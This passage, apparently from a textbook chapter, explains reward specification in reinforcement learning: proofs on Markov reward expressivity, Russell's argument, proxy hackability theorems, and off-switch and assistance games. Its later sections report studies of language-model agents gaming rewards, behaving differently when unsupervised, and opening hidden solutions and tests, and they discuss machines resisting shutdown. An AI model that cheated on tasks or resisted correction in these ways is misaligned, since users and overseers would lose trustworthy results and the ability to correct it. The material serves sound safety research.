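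The simplest counterexample in their paper has two states, two actions and a short proof. Suppose a robot guards a warehouse. Each night it takes either the north route or the south route, and the state is whether the date is odd or even (assume the two always alternate). The owner wants both routes checked, so the robot should take one on odd nights and the other on even nights. The owner doesn't care which route goes with which nights.

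A Markov reward function assigns n₁ to going north and s₁ to going south on odd nights, and n₂ and s₂ to the same choices on even nights. Let w₁ be the sum of the discount weights for odd nights and w₂ the sum for even nights. If the first night is odd and γ is 0.9, w₁ is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and w₂ is about 4.74. These sums are the same for every policy because the robot's route doesn't affect the date.

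| Odd nights | Even nights | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | Yes | w₁n₁ + w₂s₂ |
| South | North | Yes | w₁s₁ + w₂n₂ |
| North | North | No | w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ |
| South | South | No | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to w₁n₁ + w₁s₁ + w₂n₂ + w₂s₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger, so no choice of the four rewards works.

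The owner could settle for rewarding one of the acceptable policies, with a reward of 1 for going north on odd nights and 1 for going south on even nights. The robot then checks both routes as long as nothing goes wrong. But the opposite arrangement, which the owner likes equally well, has a return of 0, the lowest of the four. Suppose the north gate is locked on odd nights. The robot can still go south on odd nights and north on even ones, but it gets a higher return by going south every night, so it never checks the north route.

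This can be fixed with a little memory, if the state includes last night's route and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever tonight's route is different. Both acceptable policies then receive a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the two policies that repeat the same route every night receive 0. The proof no longer applies because tonight's route now affects tomorrow's state. If the north gate is locked on odd nights, the robot switches to the other acceptable policy.

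Adding information to the state also works for another example from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state has to include the agent's last move as well as its position, just as the chess state in the first section had to include castling rights. Each addition makes the state larger, though, so the agent has more to learn from the same amount of experience.

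### Five conditions for a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a richer definition of a goal, as a preference ordering over histories and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the designer always prefers the gamble it produces. The paper proves that a Markov reward for the goal exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and each of these four rules out goals that somebody might want.

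*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. A program that advises judges on sentencing might have to serve both justice and mercy, values that Bowling and colleagues mention as possibly impossible to compare. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a penny, but a judge torn between a harsh sentence and a lenient one will still be torn if the harsh one gets a day shorter. A reward function has to give both sentences a number, so whoever writes it has compared them, perhaps without noticing.

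*Transitivity*, the condition mentioned in the first section, rules out circular preferences. Suppose a flat-hunting program prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of rent, size and commute. Flat A ranks first for rent, second for size and third for commute. Flat B ranks third, first and second, and flat C ranks second, third and first. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so no set of scores for the flats can reproduce the program's preferences.

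*Independence* requires that the better of two options stay better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and try for the $5 million in the second. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which gives $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part should not affect which option people prefer.

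Savage, who extended the theory, made the same choices when he first saw them, then decided he had made a mistake. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reply to evidence that people are irrational, saying that their theorem is about how people express goals, not how they behave. That reply accounts for Savage, but someone who thinks it over and still wants the certain million has a goal that no reward can express.

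*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A strict safety-first rule violates this. Let A be one extra delivery, B no delivery, and C somebody's death. Under the rule, any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C it is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Most people don't follow such a rule, since they accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive to the shop, but a designer may well want a machine to follow one.

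If preferences meet these four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each history h a utility u(h). We could then set each step's reward to the utility that step adds. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before the step, so it is not yet a Markov reward.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the dependence. Let t be one step of experience and t·A be that step followed by the future A. There must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all futures A and B,

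u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So adding the same step before two futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on the step, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state this condition using only preferences between gambles. For example, when γ(t) is 1, a person with an even chance of each of two futures must not care which one the extra step delays.

The guard robot's goal breaks this condition. On each even night, the owner prefers whichever route, north or south, the robot didn't take the night before. So if the owner would prefer north with no earlier night to consider, a first night on the north route reverses that preference, and the same holds for south.

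The reward now follows almost at once. Take B to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for u(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the discounted return from the first section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. There is also a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Shortly before, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had found that if the past never changes which of two futures is better, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition called *additivity*, which makes every multiplier 1. Under additivity, the past can't change even the strength of a preference between futures.

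We know exactly which preference orderings have a Markov reward, but it is less clear that every goal is a preference ordering. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that evolution, an open-ended process in which organisms survive and replicate, is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the kind the hypothesis was meant to capture.

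### How a goal is written and what it means

Abel and Ho sort out these results using the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. The *syntax* of a goal is its written form, such as a reward function. Its *semantics* is its meaning, which in reinforcement learning is a preference ordering over policies. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning on its own. If we double every reward in the can robot's office, including the penalty for a rescue, the robot has a different reward function but the same goal.

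The same goal can be written in different ways, but it is easy to change its meaning by accident. Suppose a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and adds a smaller reward for beating the previous day's time. The best policy may then be to run slowly one day and faster the next, forever, collecting the bonus each time. The runner also needs a matching penalty for running slower than the day before, so that the bonuses and penalties cancel out and the best behaviour stays the same as under the original goal.

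The distinction also explains why it helps to write down goals instead of behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese that collects a small blue cheese on the way, and the best route that collects a small pink one instead. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It gets all three if it combines the goals before planning a route.

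A theorem about expressivity addresses only whether a reward can express a goal. Such a reward might exist and still be very hard to find, check or combine with another. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that even where the reward hypothesis holds, reward is not necessarily the simplest tool for stating a goal.

### Limits, several rewards and programs

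One alternative is to keep several rewards separate. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments used in reinforcement learning, notes that practical tasks often have conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use, and that this has led to systems with a list of rewards. A designer then needs a rule for trading them off. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards. A single Markov reward therefore cannot represent a rule that maximises the lowest of several scores, gives one score strict priority over another, or, except in trivial cases, maximises one score subject to a limit on another.

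A delivery robot illustrates the problem with limits. It can drive fast, delivering 20 parcels a day and causing 2 scratches on average, or slowly, delivering 10 and causing none. The owner wants as many parcels as possible with an average of at most 1 scratch a day. The best policy is to drive fast on a random half of the days and slowly on the rest, which averages 15 parcels and 1 scratch a day.

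The owner could replace the limit with a fine for each scratch. The robot then does best by always driving fast if the fine is worth less than 5 parcels, and by always driving slowly if it is worth more. At exactly 5, every mixture of the two scores 10, including driving fast every day, so no fine makes the policy the owner wants the only best one. Memory doesn't help either, because the limit applies to an average over what might happen, and the robot's own history doesn't show whether it has kept to the limit.

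The limit violates independence, one of the five conditions. Slow driving is better than fast driving because fast driving goes over the limit. But if a coin toss keeps the robot in the garage half the time, fast driving averages 10 parcels and 1 scratch. That is within the limit and better than the average of 5 parcels from slow driving.

Skalse and Abate set a strict requirement that the reward rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. They do this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the designer depends on how the reward ranks the others. The guard robot with the locked gate is an example of what can go wrong when that ranking is incorrect.

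They also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to where you started". In a known building, a designer could penalize every place with no way back. But those penalties would be wrong in the next building, and no single reward works in every building. This matters for safety because designers often want a machine to avoid irreversible side effects in places they haven't mapped. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with sets of acceptable policies. There may be a reward that captures a set in each of two environments, but no single reward that captures it in both.

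Goals that depend on the order of events can be written in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula could require the guard robot to visit the north gate, then the south gate, and never enter the laboratory. Researchers often turn such formulas into *reward machines*, which keep track of which parts of the task are complete and give reward accordingly. Like the record of last night's route, a reward machine adds memory, but it stores only what the goal needs.

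A designer can also write the goal as a program that produces rewards. A program can count, store information and reuse parts of other programs, so it could score a throwing game in which a ball earns two points if it bounces off the wall into a bin, but only after every bin has one ball in it. Abel and Ho list both temporal logic and reward-producing programs as able to express more than Markov rewards, but with either one the designer still has to choose between justice and mercy.

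The theorems still apply when the reward is learned from people's judgements, as is now common. Skalse and Abate point out that most of these methods fit a single Markov reward to the data. If the people have preferences that no such reward can express, the fitted reward will be wrong however much data they provide. Specialised algorithms exist for limits, strict priorities and caution about risk, but a designer has to realise that the task needs one.

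### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), the best-known defence of a single reward, proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and in doing so learned openings and tactics that earlier programmers had treated as separate problems.

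Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can express many kinds of goals in practice. It can combine several objectives with weights, and a person can supply it, which covers goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. They also say that reward can represent aversion to risk, but this can depend on what the state includes. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses to add 0 or 1, and its designer cares far more about a predictable total than a high one. The agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues explain that no Markov reward can produce this behavior unless the state includes the first result. The practical case therefore holds if designers include the running total in the state.

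The main claim of *Reward is enough* is that pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world would produce intelligence. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as a reward. AlphaZero supports their claim to some extent, but its goal was to win games such as Go, which everyone already knew how to score.

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and build a corporation. The example is meant to show that even a trivial reward can lead to impressive abilities. If so, impressive abilities are no evidence that the reward was a good one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned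 AGI* that a single number is not an adequate basis for general AI that acts as people want, and they favour several rewards. But a second reward would help with the pebble collector only if it measured something people cared about, such as the state of the beaches.

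## Why does specifying the objective become the central problem?

Even when a correct reward exists for a goal, somebody has to find it and write it down. The agent-environment model gives a machine no other source of purpose, so anything the designer leaves out of the objective has no weight when the machine compares its options. Stuart Russell's criticism of the standard model starts from this point. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that building machines this way leads almost inevitably to their taking control.

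### Russell's argument

An optimal policy is the one that scores highest on the objective as written. If two outcomes have the same score, nothing in the model favours the one people would prefer.

Russell then claims that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. This empirical claim is truer of some tasks than others. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the objective is easy to write. For a system that recommends medical treatment, the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all matter, and nobody knows them all in advance. It is less clear how often a rough objective would be good enough.

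Another claim is that a more capable machine does more harm with the same faulty objective. Part of this also follows logically, because a better optimiser scores at least as well on the objective as written. But whether people end up worse off depends on how the things they left out of the objective trade off against the things they included.

The most contested claim is that a capable machine will act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective. Under the model, a machine that can foresee and prevent a change to its objective will usually score higher on its current objective by preventing the change. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most rewards in most MDPs, the best policies tend to seek power. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that nobody had rigorously established that slight mistakes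 in a reward could therefore be catastrophic. It is also an open question whether real systems plan far enough ahead, or pursue one objective consistently enough, for the reasoning to apply.

Russell concludes that the standard model is a mistake and proposes machines that are uncertain what people want, which the next section covers.

Russell attacks the view that people should write down a fixed goal with complete certainty. Some critics object that hardly any AI researchers held this view and that few have defended it. The usual reply is that search, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning algorithms all need a specified goal, whatever their inventors thought. The main exception is research on human-robot interaction, which has grappled with objectives that are hard to write down. The reply is a good one, since Russell's argument depends on how people build machines, not on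 what they believe. Still, designers often change the objective after testing a system and disliking the results, so the idea of a fixed objective fits a single training run better than a whole project.

### A robot that is never charged for rescues

The can-collecting robot from the first section shows how a small omission in the reward can lead to bad behavior. Suppose the designer forgets to penalize rescues, giving them a reward of 0 instead of −3. The expected immediate reward for searching on a low battery rises from −1 to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Solving Bellman's equations again gives V(high) = 17.37 and V(low) = 15.90. On a low battery, searching is worth 15.90, recharging 15.63 and waiting 15.31, so the best policy is to search until the battery dies.

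The table compares three policies that all search when the battery is high. Each return is for a robot that starts fully charged, with γ = 0.9 as before.

| On a low battery | Return as written (rescue = 0) | Return as intended (rescue = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 16.95 | **16.95** |
| Search | **17.37** | 13.41 |
| Wait | 13.57 | 13.57 |

In the long run, the robot that searches on a low battery collects about 170 cans in 100 steps and the staff have to rescue it 15 times, while the robot that recharges collects 167.

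The optimiser correctly found that searching is the best policy for the reward it received, so the fault lies in the specification. The same thing can happen if the designer includes the penalty but sets it ten times too low, because the best policy switches at a penalty of about 0.32 of a can, as the first section noted.

A robot that considered only its next reward would have done slightly less damage. On a low battery, it would compare 0.8 for searching, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging, so it would wait. Under the reward the designer intended, this policy is worth 13.57, slightly more than the 13.41 of the robot that plans ahead. With the correct penalty, planning ahead would have raised the return from 13.57 to 16.95, so whether better planning helps or hurts here depends on whether the reward is correct.

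The example doesn't support the claim about resisting correction. None of the robot's actions affects its own settings, so the designer can put the −3 back.

### Objectives that leave something out

People knew about this problem before they worried about it in AI systems. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 paper on monetary policy, usually says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. They also mention a program in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track. The law has exceptions, since many measures remain useful as targets, and a runner who aims for a faster time usually gets fitter.

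*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one set of conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to cause damage. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score as far as it can.

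Their example is a system that recommends online content, but a farm makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a farmer values both the harvest and the condition of the soil, and the two can add up to at most 10 units. The value of x units of either is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. The soil can fall below zero, which is only a reference point. A program then maximises the harvest alone.

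| Harvest | Soil | Total value to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The farmer gains at first, which might well build trust in the program, and then loses without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any objective that omits an attribute eventually leads to losses as large as you like, given two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as on the farm, ensure this under some mild technical assumptions. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the farmer's soil could never drop below 0, the total value would settle at about 1, which is disappointing but not disastrous. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore requires asking how far the omitted attribute could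 fall.

The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues the same objective to the limit. If the robot instead leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, each gain in its score is a real gain for the person. That is hard to arrange because the robot has to preserve things that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to keep changing the objective to cover whatever the person cares about most at the time. The farmer would switch the program from harvest to soil once both reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also not prevent the updates, so this remedy fails if Russell is right about machines resisting correction.

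### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A *proxy* is the reward that a designer writes, as opposed to the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues call the two *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. For the can robot, recharging when the battery is low and searching when the battery is low are such a pair of policies.

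A proxy can leave something out without becoming hackable. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and all three matter equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, turns some preferences between cleaning plans into ties but never reverses one. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the designer included. It also helps that cleaning the bedroom does not make the kitchen dirtier, whereas on the farm a bigger harvest uses up the soil.

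The result is different if the robot can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards ranks every policy equally. The proof assumes a finite MDP and Markov rewards. It still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

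The can robot shows how an error in the reward can make the worse policy rank higher. Suppose the designer sets the rescue penalty at 4 when the correct value is 3. One robot searches on half of its low-battery steps and recharges on the rest. Its return is 15.50 with a penalty of 3 and 14.96 with a penalty of 4. Another robot waits on four fifths of its low-battery steps and recharges on the rest. Its return is 15.30 under either penalty because it never needs rescuing. The designer's proxy reward therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though the first is better under the true reward. If we can adjust the action probabilities freely, we can bring the returns of two policies as close together as we like, and then almost any error in the reward is enough to reverse their ranking.

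If the set of policies is finite, for example because the robot never acts at random, there is always some proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem, adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The paper also considers mistakes in an agent's model of its environment instead of its reward, and finds that a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety in that case.

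By this definition, writing 4 instead of 3 makes the can robot's reward hackable, even though the best policy is still to recharge and the designer would probably never notice. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and proposes one based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. The theorem is still useful for safety because it shows that, unless the written reward ranks policies perfectly, a designer cannot rely on it alone to ensure that every increase in score during training is a real improvement. That assurance has to come from something else, such as limits on the policies or on how hard the system optimises.

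### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Neither theorem shows that a small mistake in the objective leads to catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to fill that gap. They note that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. They worry about highly capable agents with objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. A random policy is fairly safe in their model because an agent needs skill to do great damage, and a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, would just fall over.

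They prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits required ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would typically achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p makes the bound larger because the designer's preferred safe outcome may be impossible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

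Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and maximising an arbitrary objective typically achieves 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get impractically large bounds by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of another. In a second theorem, outcomes in the same group can share a value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help to predict another's. People's preferences have much more pattern than that; for example, if a flood in one town is bad, so is a flood in the next.

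Marklund and colleagues also find that having an agent with limited capabilities can be better than having no agent, even if its objective is poor. Developers impose such limits by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early.

### Language models in small grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested what happens when language models train on a faulty reward. They used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of these, the agent receives a reward while the experimenters keep a hidden score of how well it does what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, the reward includes a penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing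 arrows on a track in the right direction. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao first gave the grids, as text, to four large models with no extra training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 but a hidden score of 13.4. Part of the failure came from the prompts, which didn't explain the objective. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

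The training experiments are better evidence about optimisation. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training in Boat Race, the 7-billion and 14-billion models both reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The 14-billion model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, though the researchers stopped its training early in both environments to save money.

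Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models settled on the first strategy that earned a reward and never found the safe one. Neither more detailed feedback on each step nor prompts that encouraged exploration helped. For Boat Race, their figures suggest more simply that the written reward gave the trained models almost no incentive to complete laps instead of stepping back and forth, however much they explored. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth.

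Other results fit Russell's argument less neatly. In Absent Supervisor, the larger model scored higher on both the observed reward and the designer's standard, and the gap stayed at about 15 points. A correct reward also did not always prevent failure. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward matches the designer's aim, the smaller models misidentified water as the goal and learned to walk into it, because drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering. In an environment designed to test whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the top hidden score by accident, because it misidentified the tile that could shut it down as something to collect and walked straight onto it.

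### How often current agents cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in current commercial and open models. It gave nine AI agents difficult tasks, such as proving a conjecture or designing a protein, in settings where the user clearly expected honest work. Each setting offered a way to cheat, often a clue that led to somebody else's answer. An agent counted as cheating only if it tried to use the clue. Averaged over ten categories, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. These averages include one category that is a score rather than a rate, measuring how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. The same agent's results could vary widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every professional office task but in only 2% of board games.

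The results are mixed on whether more capable systems exploit faulty objectives more. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and used fewer of those they found. But the average cheating rate across the nine categories that involve tools fell from 48.8% for Claude Opus 5 to about 11% for the later Opus 5.5. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because models also differ in their training, prompts and design.

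Comparing models within one family shows more clearly what training contributes. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning. We would expect this difference if optimising a reward teaches a model to look for loopholes, but it comes from only one pair of models.

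In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested whether warnings keep agents from reading a task's official solution and hidden tests. For 89 programming tasks, they left these files in a folder that the agent could open. Software recorded every access, so nobody had to judge the agent's intentions. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, so some of the cases without a warning are ambiguous. In one, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened the files.

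| Model | No warning | General warning about shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages depend on the test, so they don't measure a fixed tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran all the models except Gemini on two other tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one, where the only way to pass was to break the specification, and on at most 2% in the other. The effect of warnings also varies by setting. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which uses machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, a cautionary prompt lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, from above 50%.

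In the table, adding the missing instruction to the specification nearly solved the problem for four of the five models. But Roth and colleagues could write that instruction only because they had planted the files themselves. They regard the general warning as the realistic case, since a designer usually doesn't know which loopholes exist. With that warning, every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of its runs.

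## Does it help to leave the machine unsure of its objective?

Stuart Russell would repair the standard model by keeping the agent, the environment and the objective, but placing the objective in people instead of in the machine. The machine must work out the objective while it acts. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell states three principles for such machines: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, permissions, inaction and the things and institutions people have built.

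The machine should satisfy the preferences it infers, not adopt them as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that the person wants coffee. It should then make coffee for the person, not start wanting coffee itself.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a game for two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now call it an *assistance game*. It consists of:

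- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- Θ, the set of possible objectives, one of which, θ, is the true one
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over starting states and objectives, and a discount rate γ

Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair amounts to solving a partially observable MDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. The robot therefore only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ.

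Because the person and the robot share a payoff, the person can gain by acting in a way that teaches the robot what they value. In one of the paper's examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person did that here, the robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the person is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

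### When uncertainty changes behaviour

Uncertainty about the objective affects a machine's behavior only if the machine can still get more evidence about it. Suppose the can-collecting robot considers rescue penalties of 3 and 0 equally likely. If it can never find out which is right, its expected return depends only on the average, so it behaves exactly like a robot that is certain the penalty is 1.5. Both recharge when their batteries are low.

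The uncertainty starts to matter if the staff can tell the robot the penalty. Half the time they would say 0, and the robot could then raise its return from 16.95 to 17.37 by searching on a low battery. The answer is therefore worth about 0.2 of a can on average, and the robot should ask if asking would reduce its return by less than that.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve anything while off. In the game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

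Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Good actions then contribute 6(1 − e) and bad ones contribute −4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. That is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

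| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With equal stakes like these, the robot defers whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. It therefore defers less as it grows more confident, which is sometimes the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

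Whatever the numbers, waiting for a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is because free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off. But the person's choice has to carry information. If the person tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 1 in the first example, and the robot would act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon confirm in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

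A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Suppose the evidence justifies 95% confidence and the person errs 20% of the time. A well-calibrated robot acts and earns 9 on average, while a robot whose designer has fixed its confidence at 60% waits and earns 7.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

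### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot has the right prior, so the true objective must be among those it considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen after a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action in both cases.

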